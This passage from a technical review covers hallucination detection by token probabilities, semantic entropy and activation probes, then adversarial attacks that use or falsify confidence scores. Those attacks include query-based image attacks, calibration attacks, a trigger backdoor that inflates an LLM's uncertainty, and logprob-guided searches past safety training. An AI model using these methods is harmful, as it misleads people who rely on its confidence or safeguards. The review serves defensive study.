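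These figures may exaggerate the effect because they come from grouping answers by shared pairs of words. If a base model's answers vary more in wording, this method can split paraphrases into separate groups and make the answers look more diverse in meaning than they are. Lower diversity can also help a detector, if post-training makes the model more consistent on questions it gets right. It hurts detection only if the model also becomes consistent on questions it gets wrong.

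The more important question is therefore whether semantic entropy still separates right from wrong answers after post-training, and the evidence is mixed. It worked well in the *Nature* study, where all the models were chat models. DeepSeek-V3, also a chat model, still gave three different birthdays. But Liu found an AUROC of about 0.51 on 200 TruthfulQA questions, even when he grouped the answers with an entailment model. However, TruthfulQA tests misconceptions, which models tend to repeat consistently, and Farquhar and colleagues had excluded this kind of error from the start.

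The low scores for GPT-5.4 suggest that the problem may be worse in newer models, but they aren't directly comparable with those in *Nature*. Pawar and colleagues used different questions, grouped answers by their embeddings, and included the passages for SQuAD, which Farquhar and colleagues had withheld. Comparing the base and chat versions of several recent models, with the same questions and entailment model, would give a clearer answer.

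Sampling at a higher temperature makes the answers more varied but doesn't reliably improve hallucination detection. Liu found that the answers still formed a single group on 38% of TruthfulQA questions at a temperature of 1.5, compared with 62% at 0.3. When Pawar and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.5 to 1.2, the average AUROC of Stacked rose from 0.634 to 0.706 on HotpotQA but fell from 0.700 to 0.461 on AmbigQA.

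Post-training seems to narrow the choice of answer more than the choice of individual tokens. In the models descended from Mistral 7B, average token entropy fell by about a third, from 1.18 nats in the base model to 0.78 after DPO. On the TruthfulQA questions where all ten answers fell into one group, token entropy had an AUROC of only 0.60, but semantic entropy is 0 for all of those questions, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

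## Detecting hallucinations from the token probabilities of one answer

Measuring token entropy requires only one answer, not ten sampled ones. A model already computes token probabilities as it writes, so a detector that uses only those adds almost no computation. The difficulty is combining what may be hundreds of probabilities into one score that tends to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

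### What an average hides

Suppose someone asks a model about a small museum, and the model answers, "The museum opened in 1974 and its first director was Anna Keller." The table gives invented probabilities for the answer's 13 tokens, counting the year as one token.

| The | museum | opened | in | 1974 | and | its | first | director | was | Anna | Keller | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
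| 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The average logprob is −0.22, which corresponds to a geometric mean of 0.80 per token. An answer in which every token had a probability of 0.80 would get the same score, although no token would stand out as unlikely. In a longer answer, the year would affect the average even less. If it appeared with 199 other tokens that were, on average, as likely as the rest of this sentence, it would lower the geometric mean only from 0.94 to 0.93.

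The lowest token probability, 0.12, belongs to the year. But the minimum can also fall on a harmless choice of words. If the model had opened with "Founded" at a probability of 0.10, the minimum would have come from that word and would not have indicated any doubt about the year.

A low probability also has more than one explanation, and entropy helps to distinguish them. Suppose a model answers 1974, a token it gave a probability of 0.12. If it gave 0.11 to each of eight other years, the entropy at that position is 2.20 nats, equivalent to nine equally likely options, so the answer was a guess. If it gave the remaining 0.88 to 1972, the entropy is only 0.37 nats. The low probability then means that 1972 was much more likely, but sampling happened to pick 1974.

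### Entropy at the first token

In a short factual answer, the model often commits itself with its first word. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, therefore measure entropy only at the first token that carries content, skipping punctuation and lead-ins such as "Answer:". The model answers once, always taking the most likely token. The detector then rescales the 100 largest probabilities at that position to sum to 1, computes their entropy $H$ and converts it to a confidence score:

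$$\varphi = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 100}$$

The score is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 tokens are equally likely. It isn't the probability that the answer is right. For example, a model that gives two first tokens 50% each has an entropy of 0.69 and a score of 0.85.

Gabriel and Wang tested the score with three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and PopQA, another set of short factual questions. Its average AUROC was 0.820, compared with 0.700 for stated confidence and 0.793 for semantic agreement, the share of ten sampled answers that mean the same as the main one. The advantage over semantic agreement was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so they claim only to match sampling, but their method needs one answer instead of eleven. Combining the two scores raised the AUROC by only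 0.021, which suggests that sampling mostly detects uncertainty that is already visible in the first token.

The method is less reliable when right and wrong answers begin with the same token. If the model's vocabulary splits 1974 into "19" and "74", the first token may have a probability near 1 even when many second tokens are about equally likely. The same problem can arise when the right and wrong answers are people who share a first name. Gabriel and Wang tested only short answers in English, where this may not matter much.

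### The distribution of entropies

A longer answer has many positions where doubt could show. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, compare an answer's entropies with those of correct answers. The developer first pools the entropies of all tokens in a set of answers known to be right. Let $\hat F_0(z)$ be the share of those tokens with an entropy of at most $z$. A new answer with mean entropy $\bar h$ and highest entropy $h_{\max}$ then gets a Calibrated Entropy Score (CES) of

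$$\mathrm{CES} = \sqrt{\hat F_0(\bar h)\cdot\hat F_0(h_{\max})}.$$

For example, if the answer's mean entropy is higher than that of 70% of the reference tokens and its maximum is higher than that of 98%, the score is 0.83. This score only compares the answer with the reference set, so despite its name, it doesn't mean the answer has an 83% chance of being wrong.

Villani and colleagues ran 80 experiments across ten models and eight question-answering datasets, with 500 answers per experiment. In every experiment, the token entropies of wrong and right answers had differently shaped distributions, even after the researchers shifted both to the same mean. The differences were small, with a median distance of 0.10 between the two distributions before that shift. This means that in the median experiment, the shares of tokens above any entropy cut-off differed by at most 10 percentage points.

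The extra information about shape also improves detection very little. In the paper's main results table, which covers Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, the AUROC of CES ranged from 0.57 to 0.79 across the datasets. Its difference from the AUROC of plain perplexity ranged from −0.013 to +0.021, less than the uncertainty in the figures. CES did better than semantic entropy in 72% of all 80 experiments, using a fraction of the compute. The researchers built the reference set from the same answers they tested on. This probably didn't inflate the scores much, because a version that ignored the labels and pooled all 500 answers did just as well.

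The maximum becomes less useful as answers get longer. If the token entropies in a correct answer are independent draws from the reference distribution, as the paper's theory assumes, $\hat F_0(h_{\max})$ averages about $m/(m+1)$ for an answer of $m$ tokens, or 0.91 for 10 tokens and 0.99 for 100. Long answers therefore have a second factor close to 1 whether they are right or wrong, and the score depends almost entirely on the mean. The test is also weak for answers shorter than about 10 tokens, as Villani and colleagues note.

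### Reading the probabilities in order

Pooling the entropies discards their order. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) instead treats the probabilities as a time series. For each token, its detector takes the logprobs of the chosen token and 19 alternatives, along with five features computed from them, such as entropy and the rank of the chosen token. A small network with 5 million parameters processes the sequence in both directions, so its output at each position can depend on the positions before and after it. The network then averages its outputs over the 15% of positions where they are strongest, so that a short uncertain stretch still affects the result in a long fluent text.

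Shapiro and colleagues trained the detector on about 60,000 labelled responses in four categories, including summaries and chat, and tested it on ten categories, including mathematics and code. They report macro-F1, which averages a detector's performance on hallucinated and sound responses, so a detector that always gives the more common verdict scores badly. A perfect detector scores 1. With probabilities from Llama 3.1 8B, HALT scored 0.670, while the best classifier that used only summary statistics of each response scored 0.430. With a single logprob per token, HALT scored 0.593, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on the probabilities of alternative tokens.

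The comparison may exaggerate the value of order. Coin flips would give a macro-F1 of roughly 0.45 to 0.5 if between half and four-fifths of the responses were hallucinated, so the classifier on summary statistics did no better than chance. Perhaps its threshold, which the researchers set once for all ten categories, didn't suit most of them. HALT ranked responses with an AUROC of 0.72, against 0.56 for a detector that used only their length.

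The probabilities in these tests came from feeding existing responses through Llama, which may not have written them. They might reveal errors more or less well in text that the same model has just generated. A developer could use the same method to check text from a service that returns no logprobs, by running it through an open model.

### Carrying a detector to new questions

HALT and CES need reference data, and a detector fitted to one kind of question may fail on another. The average logprob needs no training, which could make it more robust to such changes. Nguyen (2026), in *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, tested this for routing, where a small local model answers most questions and passes the hard ones to a larger model in the cloud.

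The usual approach is to train a router, a classifier that predicts from the question alone whether the local model will answer it correctly. Nguyen trained a simple router for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options. On other MMLU-Pro questions, the average AUROC was 0.662 for the router and 0.681 for the average logprob. On TriviaQA, it fell to 0.546 for the router, little better than chance, and rose to 0.782 for the logprob.

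Nguyen's explanation is that the router learns which topics in MMLU-Pro are hard, which is of little use for trivia. The logprob reflects how the model generated its answer. The router was a simplified version of the published RouteLLM system, so a stronger one might transfer better. The router also decides in under a millisecond, whereas the logprob is available only after the local model has written an answer, which takes several seconds.

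With an AUROC of 0.68, using logprobs to choose which questions to send to the cloud model was only slightly better than choosing at random. Sending the least confident 40% of MMLU-Pro questions raised overall accuracy from 35.8% to 55.8%. But the cloud model was right 78.7% of the time, so sending a random 40% would have given about 53.0%, less than 3 percentage points lower. The advantage was about 1 point when 20% of questions were sent and about 4 points when 80% were sent.

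### Probes on a model's activations

Output probabilities are only the last step of a long computation. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the model's activations, the numbers the network computes for each token before producing its output. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses probes to detect invented names, dates and citations while the model is still writing.

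The researchers had open chat models write long answers on many subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date or citation and labelled it as supported or not. The researchers used these labels to train linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations at one layer and convert it to a probability for each token. For a stronger version, they also trained LoRA adapters in the layers below. Each name or date received the highest score of any of its tokens, so its score wasn't averaged with those from the rest of the answer.

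The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. LongFact contains requests for detailed factual answers, and HealthBench contains medical questions. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the score applies to the whole solution.

| Detector | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
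| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with LoRA | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

On long texts, both probes beat all three measures of uncertainty by a wide margin. Their advantage is less clear on short answers. With Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.94 and the linear probe 0.92. This may be because a short answer leaves the model few choices besides the fact itself, while a long text contains many tokens whose low probability reflects only style or order.

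Even the probes are far from reliable. The best probe catches about 70% of the unsupported names and dates in long texts if it is allowed to wrongly flag 10% of the supported ones. When Obeso and colleagues used probes to make models withhold doubtful answers, meaningfully reducing hallucinations also meant losing about half of the correct answers. The labels also contain mistakes. In one check, the labelling process found 81% of deliberately inserted errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged names and dates.

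Users of a commercial API can't read the model's activations, so they can't run a probe on it. If the API returns logprobs, they can expect useful warnings on short factual questions but much weaker ones on long texts. They could also pass the text through an open model that has a probe, which doesn't require logprobs. Obeso and colleagues tested this with five open models. A probe's AUROC on another model's text was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on text from the model it was trained on. But all the probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because a small model doesn't contain the knowledge needed to check a large one. A probe on a small open model might therefore miss many errors by a leading commercial system.

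### Differences between kinds of task

Results from separate studies are hard to compare. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, Obeso and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.94 for token entropy, while Gabriel and Wang report 0.79 for entropy at the first token. The methods differ slightly, but the studies also use different prompts and different ways of deciding which answers are wrong.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests 16 detectors on the same answers with the same labels, using 17 datasets and four models from the Llama and Qwen families. The table shows AUROC averaged over the four models. The probe is SAPLMA.

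| Task | Perplexity | P(True) | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Summaries | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| School mathematics | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| University-level science | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Code | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Calls to software tools | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
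| Multiple choice in many languages | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The figure for semantic entropy on tool calls covers only the two Llama models.

Perplexity, which needs only one answer and no training, roughly matched or beat semantic entropy on every kind of task. Li and colleagues sampled five answers per question instead of the usual ten, which may have disadvantaged semantic entropy. The probe had the best average on five of the eight tasks, but it had been trained on other examples from each dataset, which isn't possible without labelled data.

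Perplexity worked best on tool calls, which have a rigid format, so there are few harmless reasons for a token to be unlikely. Summaries were difficult for every detector, and none scored above 0.70 on them with any model. Several methods that use activations, including CCS, did worse than perplexity on most tasks.

The choice of model matters almost as much as the task. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.83 on tool calls by Llama 3.1 8B but 0.66 on those by Llama 3.2 3B. The weakest results may be inflated. None of the more than 500 values in the paper's main table is below 0.5, although detectors with no signal should score below 0.5 about half the time. This could happen if the researchers chose the direction of each score after seeing the results.

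### Confidence over a reasoning trace

When a model reasons before it answers, the token probabilities of the final answer are usually a poor measure of its uncertainty. The model has usually settled on an answer by then, as in the experiments of Damani and colleagues, so the answer's tokens have probabilities close to 1 even if the reasoning contains a mistake.

*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) compared scores computed from the final answer alone with scores computed from the whole text, including the reasoning. It used three sets of school mathematics problems and five open models, two of which were reasoning models. For every combination of model and dataset, the average token probability had a lower ECE when taken over the whole text than over the answer tokens alone, although some of the confidence intervals overlapped. *On Calibration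 of Modern Language Models*, an ICML paper with a nearly identical abstract, also reports that the probabilities of individual tokens can be saturated close to 1, while patterns over the whole trace are more reliable.

The ECE could be lower just because the average over the whole text happens to be closer to the model's accuracy. But Ma and colleagues also found small, consistent differences in probability between correct and incorrect traces, and these add up over many tokens. Suppose token logprobs average −0.10 in correct traces and −0.13 in incorrect ones, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both. A single token separates the two with an AUROC of only about 0.53. If the tokens varied independently, the average over 400 of them would have a standard deviation of 0.015, and the AUROC would be about 0.92. Real tokens influence one another, so the gain would be smaller.

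The result differs from the museum example, where averaging hid the error, probably because of how far the error spreads. A wrong year affects one token in an otherwise correct text, while a model that has made a mistake in a calculation may be slightly less certain at many later steps.

Ma and colleagues also tested two methods that need more computation. One is P(True), which normally requires the model to reread the question and its whole answer. When they appended the check to the original response instead, calibration was similar and the model processed 88% fewer tokens.

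The other method, Monte Carlo dropout, keeps the reasoning fixed and recomputes the probabilities of the answer tokens several times, each time with a different random part of the network switched off. The detector measures the disagreement between these passes at each answer token:

$$\mathrm{BALD} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t)$$

Here $p_t$ is the distribution in pass $t$ and $\bar p$ is the average over all $T$ passes. If one pass gives two options 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the disagreement is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. If both passes give 0.5 and 0.5, it is zero, because the two distributions are the same. Ma and colleagues found that this variation revealed uncertainty even when the answer never changed, but the method requires running the model's network oneself.

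With as few as 50 labelled examples, Ma and colleagues could often correct poorly calibrated scores using isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from scores to observed accuracy. The fitted curves didn't always work for another dataset or model. Computing scores over the whole trace also requires logprobs for the reasoning, which the APIs of newer reasoning models may not provide.

### Errors made with high confidence

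All these detectors assume that a model's probabilities are different when it is wrong. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) challenged this assumption in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*. They tested models for both knowledge and certainty, and found that a model can give a false answer with high certainty even when it has the correct knowledge. These errors are therefore different from misconceptions that a model has learned as fact. They occurred consistently across models and datasets, and existing methods for reducing hallucinations worked poorly on them.

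False information in the prompt can also produce confident errors, which is a risk for systems that look up documents and insert them into the prompt. In an example from *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026), Qwen2.5 7B names Joe Biden when asked for the US president, which was correct when its developers trained it. The top token's logit is 30.6, ahead of the next by 4.75, which gives it a probability of about 98% among the tokens listed. When the prompt includes a sentence claiming that an "Oliver Trump" won the 2024 election, the model outputs the false name. The top logit is then 45.3, ahead of the next by 13.2, which gives it a probability above 99.999%.

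Zhou and colleagues tested how false passages affect models' uncertainty, using 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, a set of Google searches. GPT-4.1 mini rewrote the supporting passages to include plausible errors. Three models then answered each question 15 times without a passage, with the correct passage and with the false one. The researchers selected the questions that a model mostly answered correctly on its own but got wrong with the false passage. In all three models, these wrong answers had low uncertainty, often lower than the correct answers the model had given on its own.

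These measurements are limited because the researchers calculated uncertainty from the size of the largest logits, not from softmax probabilities, and compared only the most confident tokens in each answer. The comparison shows that parts of the wrong answers had very high confidence, but it doesn't show that every token did.

Token probabilities measure how likely an answer is given the prompt, and they include no separate check on whether the prompt is true. When the prompt clearly states something false, an answer that repeats it is very predictable. The model's high confidence may then be an accurate estimate of how likely that answer is to follow the prompt, even though the answer is false.

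A threshold can't catch an error whose score looks like that of a right answer. Suppose a fraction $\rho$ of all errors has the same distribution of scores as the right answers. A threshold that flags a fraction $\alpha$ of the right answers then flags the same fraction of those errors. Even if it catches every other error, the total share it catches is at most

$$1 - \rho + \rho\,\alpha.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, for example, no threshold can catch more than 55% of the errors. Catching more requires a stricter threshold, which also flags more right answers. Perfect calibration wouldn't solve this either, because about one in 100 answers given with 99% confidence would still be wrong, and its confidence wouldn't distinguish it from the rest.

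The share of errors that are confident depends on the model, the questions and the score, but the formula gives an upper limit for any particular test. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, token entropy caught 30% of the unsupported names and dates that Llama 3.3 70B wrote on LongFact, so at most 77% of them could have been indistinguishable from supported ones. On TriviaQA, it caught 55% of the same model's wrong answers, for a limit of 50%, and 86% of Llama 3.1 8B's, for a limit of 15%. The true shares may be much lower, since many of the missed errors could have scores just below the threshold.

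Common misconceptions are especially hard to detect. Zhou and colleagues found that the average logprob had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.81 on TriviaQA but only 0.55 to 0.60 on TruthfulQA, which tests for such misconceptions. Their best probes reached 0.73 to 0.79 on TruthfulQA, so the activations contain some information about these errors that the average logprob does not. However, they tested the probes on ordinary questions, not on answers that followed a false passage. To catch errors caused by a false passage, a developer would also have to check the passage against another source.

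## Adversarial inputs that use or falsify a confidence score

A false passage in a prompt can make a language model confidently wrong even if the falsehood is an honest mistake. An attacker can also choose an input for its effect on the model. Researchers have studied such attacks mostly on image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can make the classifier mislabel an image it had classified correctly. They call the altered image an adversarial example.

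An attacker can use the confidence score to guide a search for an image that the classifier gets wrong. An attacker can also falsify the score without changing the classifier's answer, which harms anyone who relies on the score to decide which answers to trust.

### Searching with the score

Someone who has a network's weights can compute the gradient, a list of slopes that give the effect of each pixel on the confidence in the right label. Changing every pixel in the direction that lowers this confidence often produces an adversarial example in a few steps. Someone who can only send images and read the scores has to estimate the gradient from differences between scores. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, did this with the formula

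$$\hat g_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h},$$

where $f$ is the score the attacker wants to lower, $x$ is the image, and $h e_i$ is a small change to pixel $i$ alone.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, with brightness $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, and the classifier's confidence in the right label is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-4x_1 + 2x_2)}.$$

The attacker doesn't know this formula. Both pixels in the image are 0.5, which gives a confidence of 0.7311. The attacker sends four slightly altered copies of the image.

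| Change | Confidence |
|---|---|
| $x_1$ raised to 0.51 | 0.7389 |
| $x_1$ lowered to 0.49 | 0.7231 |
| $x_2$ raised to 0.51 | 0.7271 |
| $x_2$ lowered to 0.49 | 0.7350 |

Dividing the differences by 0.02 gives slopes of about 0.8 for $x_1$ and −0.4 for $x_2$, so the attacker lowers $x_1$ and raises $x_2$. Moving each by 0.2 lowers the confidence to 0.45, and the classifier picks the other label. The other three combinations of 0.2 moves would have left the answer correct. All four test copies got the same label, so an attacker who saw only labels would not have learned from them which way to move each pixel.

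The attacker needs only a score with enough digits to show the effect of each change. Rounded to two decimals, the score would be 0.73 after either change to $x_2$, and the attacker would estimate a slope of zero. Changing $x_2$ by 0.05 instead of 0.01 would reveal the difference again, so rounding makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, takes 268,203 numbers as input, so estimating one full gradient would take 536,406 queries. Chen and colleagues instead estimated 128 slopes at a time and searched for a coarse noise pattern, which they enlarged to the size of the image. They allowed up to 384,000 queries per image, enough for 192,000 slope estimates, and fooled the network on 88.9% of 150 images.

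An attacker can also succeed without estimating a gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changes the colour of one randomly placed square at a time and keeps the change only if it shrinks the right label's lead over the next label. The squares get smaller as the search goes on, and no colour value may differ from the original by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

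On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, successful attacks took an average of 197 queries for Inception-v3, 73 for ResNet-50 and 31 for VGG-16. At most 0.3% of attacks failed. Scattering the altered pixels at random instead of grouping them in squares raised the average for ResNet-50 from 73 to 339 queries.

Attackers can also use exposed scores to defeat defences that hide only the gradient. One classifier of handwritten digits was 70.6% accurate under a single run of a standard gradient attack, but only 2.6% accurate under the Square Attack, which uses scores and no gradients. Researchers have used exposed token probabilities to guide searches for inputs that get past the safety training of language models.

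### Searching with only the label

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) showed that an attacker can still succeed when, as a countermeasure, the classifier returns only a label and no score. The paper's Boundary Attack starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, such as random noise. It takes small random steps towards the photograph that the attacker wants misclassified, and keeps only those that leave the answer wrong. The final image looks almost exactly like the photograph but lies just across the boundary between two labels, so the classifier still gets it wrong.

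| Attack | What the attacker sees | Network | Queries per image | When the search ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Scores | Inception-v3 | Up to 384,000 | After a fixed number of steps |
| Square Attack | Scores | Inception-v3 | 197 on average | At the first wrong answer |
| Square Attack | Scores | ResNet-50 | 73 on average | At the first wrong answer |
| Boundary Attack | Labels | ResNet-50 | 1,200,000 on average | When the change stops shrinking |

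On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack used about 16,000 times as many queries as the Square Attack. This ratio greatly exaggerates how much seeing scores helps, because the Square Attack stops once a change within its size limit causes a wrong answer, while the Boundary Attack keeps shrinking the change. Brendel and colleagues note that the Boundary Attack needs far fewer queries if the change only has to be imperceptible. ZOO is a closer comparison because it also tries to keep the change small. Its query limit was about a third of the Boundary Attack's query count, though on a different network.

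An attacker can fool a network on some images without seeing its confidence scores. The Square Attack begins by adding vertical stripes, which doesn't require any scores, and it needed a median of one query on VGG-16. The stripes alone therefore fooled the network on at least half of the images where the attack succeeded.

Label-only attacks have also improved. *ADBA* (2024) reports high success with few queries on six ImageNet networks. Brendel and colleagues had already fooled two commercial image-recognition models using only the labels they returned, although most of these images needed larger changes than images for the research networks did, and some had slightly visible noise. Hiding scores therefore makes an attack need more queries, which may be enough to stop it if the provider charges for queries or limits them, but it doesn't make a classifier immune.

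### Changing the confidence but not the answer

Many systems act on a classifier's answer only when its confidence is high, and pass the rest to a person. An attacker can sabotage such a system without changing any of the classifier's answers. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) altered images to lower the classifier's confidence in right answers and raise it in wrong ones. If a change to an image would alter the classifier's answer, their program halves the change and tries again.

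They tested the attack on five networks trained on ImageNet and measured the damage by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). To compute it, a network's answers are accepted one at a time, from most to least confident, and the error rate among those accepted so far is recorded at each step. The AURC is the average of these error rates. Lower is better, and a confidence score that ranks answers at random has an AURC equal to the network's overall error rate.

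The table gives the AURC before the attack and after it changes each colour value by at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Network | Accuracy, before and after | AURC of a random ranking | AURC before | AURC after, weights unknown | AURC after, weights known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.0% | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 77.7% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.9% | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
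| DenseNet161 | 77.2% | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| VGG16 | 73.5% | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

When the attacker had the weights, ranking answers by confidence was much worse than ranking them at random for every network. For EfficientNetB0, almost all of the most confident 20% of answers were wrong. Without the weights, the damage was smaller but still severe. It was worst for ResNet50, probably because the attacker had computed the input changes on ten other ResNet50 networks.

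In this setting, the attacker used the target network only to get labels, so hiding its confidence scores from outsiders would not have protected internal users who rely on them.

The changes can be tiny because no image has to cross the boundary between two labels. A limit of 0.005 is little more than one step between the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Galil and El-Yaniv also report damage from changes of 0.0005, but these are about an eighth of a step, so saving the image in an ordinary format would probably erase them.

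The attacker's main practical obstacle is having to know which answers are right. Another accurate model could supply this information. Some attackers might not need it, for example if they want a lender's model to give high confidence scores whenever it approves a loan and low ones whenever it refuses.

### Calibration attacks

In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) measured how this kind of manipulation affects the ECE. They attacked a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT) on CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (photographs of objects) and images of German traffic signs. Their main experiments used a version of the Square Attack that kept a change only if it moved the confidence in the desired direction without changing the predicted label.

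The table shows the ECE before the attack and after each of three versions of it. The combined attack lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones.

| Network and images | Accuracy | Before | Confidence lowered | Confidence raised | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 88.1% | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| ResNet, Caltech-101 | 96.6% | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
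| ResNet, traffic signs | 97.2% | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| ViT, Caltech-101 | 96.1% | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| ViT, traffic signs | 94.7% | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.52 |

The combined attack took a median of 42 to 287 queries per image, depending on the network and dataset. In further tests, the attacks were highly effective even when no colour value changed by more than 0.05.

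In theory, the combined attack could do even more damage. With $K$ classes and accuracy $q$, the worst case gives every wrong answer a confidence of 1 and every right answer a confidence of $1/K$, the lowest that can still win. The ECE is then

$$(1-q)\cdot 1 + q\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) = 1 - \frac{q}{K},$$

or 0.99 for the ResNet on CIFAR-100. Obadinma and colleagues explain the gap between this and 0.61 by the limited number of search steps. Another likely reason is that the search stops once the top two labels are almost tied, which can happen when each has nearly 50%.

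Raising confidence takes more queries than lowering it. For CIFAR-100 images on which the ResNet had a confidence of about 0.9, lowering it by 10 points took a median of 6 queries, while raising it by about as much took 31. Softmax explains at least part of this. With two classes, lowering the confidence from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces the difference between the logits by 0.8, while raising it to 0.99 increases the difference by 2.4.

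The ECE can also fail to flag an attack that raises confidence. In four of the six rows, the ECE went down after this attack, because the networks were usually right and had been somewhat underconfident. For the ResNet on Caltech-101, average confidence rose from 93.6% to 99.2%. This looks like better calibration, but with scores so close to 100%, it is harder to use confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones.

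### Backdoors in a model's uncertainty

An attacker who can tamper with a model's training can add a backdoor instead of altering each input separately. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024) describes a backdoor that makes a language model much more uncertain on multiple-choice questions containing the trigger, without changing its predicted answer. The paper reports that this worked on several models and datasets.

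Such a backdoor could make a system withhold good answers or overwhelm its reviewers with false alarms. Obadinma and colleagues describe a 2023 attack on image classifiers with the opposite effect, in which altered training data created high confidence around chosen out-of-distribution inputs. A detector that identifies out-of-distribution inputs by their low confidence would then miss them.

### Why accuracy checks miss these attacks

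A developer who monitors only accuracy would not notice an attack that changes only a classifier's confidence. Suppose a lender's model assesses 1,000 applications and gets 900 right. The lender acts only on the 500 most confident assessments, of which 5 are wrong. If an attacker changes the confidence scores so that all 100 errors fall in this group, the group's error rate rises from 1% to 20%, but accuracy over all 1,000 applications is still 90%.

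The error rate among high-confidence answers would reveal the problem, but the lender may not learn for years which loans fail. Average confidence is available immediately, and it fell from 92% to 47% when Obadinma and colleagues lowered the ResNet's confidence on CIFAR-100. But they attacked every test image. An attacker who altered one image in a hundred would lower the average by less than half a percentage point.

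Detectors of adversarial images are also less reliable against calibration attacks. On CIFAR-100, the feature-based Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.998 against the original Square Attack but 0.89 against the combined calibration attack. For SpectralDefense, another detector, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.72. Detection worked better on traffic signs, where all three detectors in the study had an AUROC of at least 0.87 against calibration attacks that used the network's weights.

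### How far the defences held

Ensembles helped against small changes. When Galil and El-Yaniv limited changes to the input to 0.0005 and used the weights, the AURC rose to 0.27 for a single ResNet50 but only to 0.13 for an ensemble of ten. When the limit was 0.005, the ensemble's AURC rose to 0.51, almost as bad as the single network's 0.56.

Obadinma and colleagues averaged the outputs of a ResNet and a ViT, then tested the pair on images designed to lower the ViT's confidence. The pair's ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, far less than for the ViT alone. However, the attack targeted only the ViT, and an attack on both networks might raise the ECE further.

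Galil and El-Yaniv conclude that standard adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, gave EfficientNetB0 no significant protection. Their figures are slightly more favourable than that. When the attacker knew the network's weights and changes were limited to 0.0005, the AURC was 0.14 with adversarial training and 0.29 without it, but this advantage disappeared at a limit of 0.005. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that standard adversarial training uses changes large enough to alter the label, so it doesn't prepare a network for smaller ones.

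They also attacked SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output trained to decide which answers to reject. In one version trained on CIFAR-10, the attack raised the error rate among accepted answers from 0.7% to 8.3%.

Obadinma and colleagues compared existing defences with two of their own, adversarial training on calibration attacks and compression scaling. Compression scaling raises low confidence scores into a narrower, higher range, on the assumption that an accurate classifier should usually be confident. It was the strongest method overall, but they still found significant limitations in every approach. If compression scaling preserves the order of the scores, as it appears to from its formula, it can reduce the ECE but can't undo the attacker's reordering of right and wrong answers.

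## Telling whether a text was in the training data

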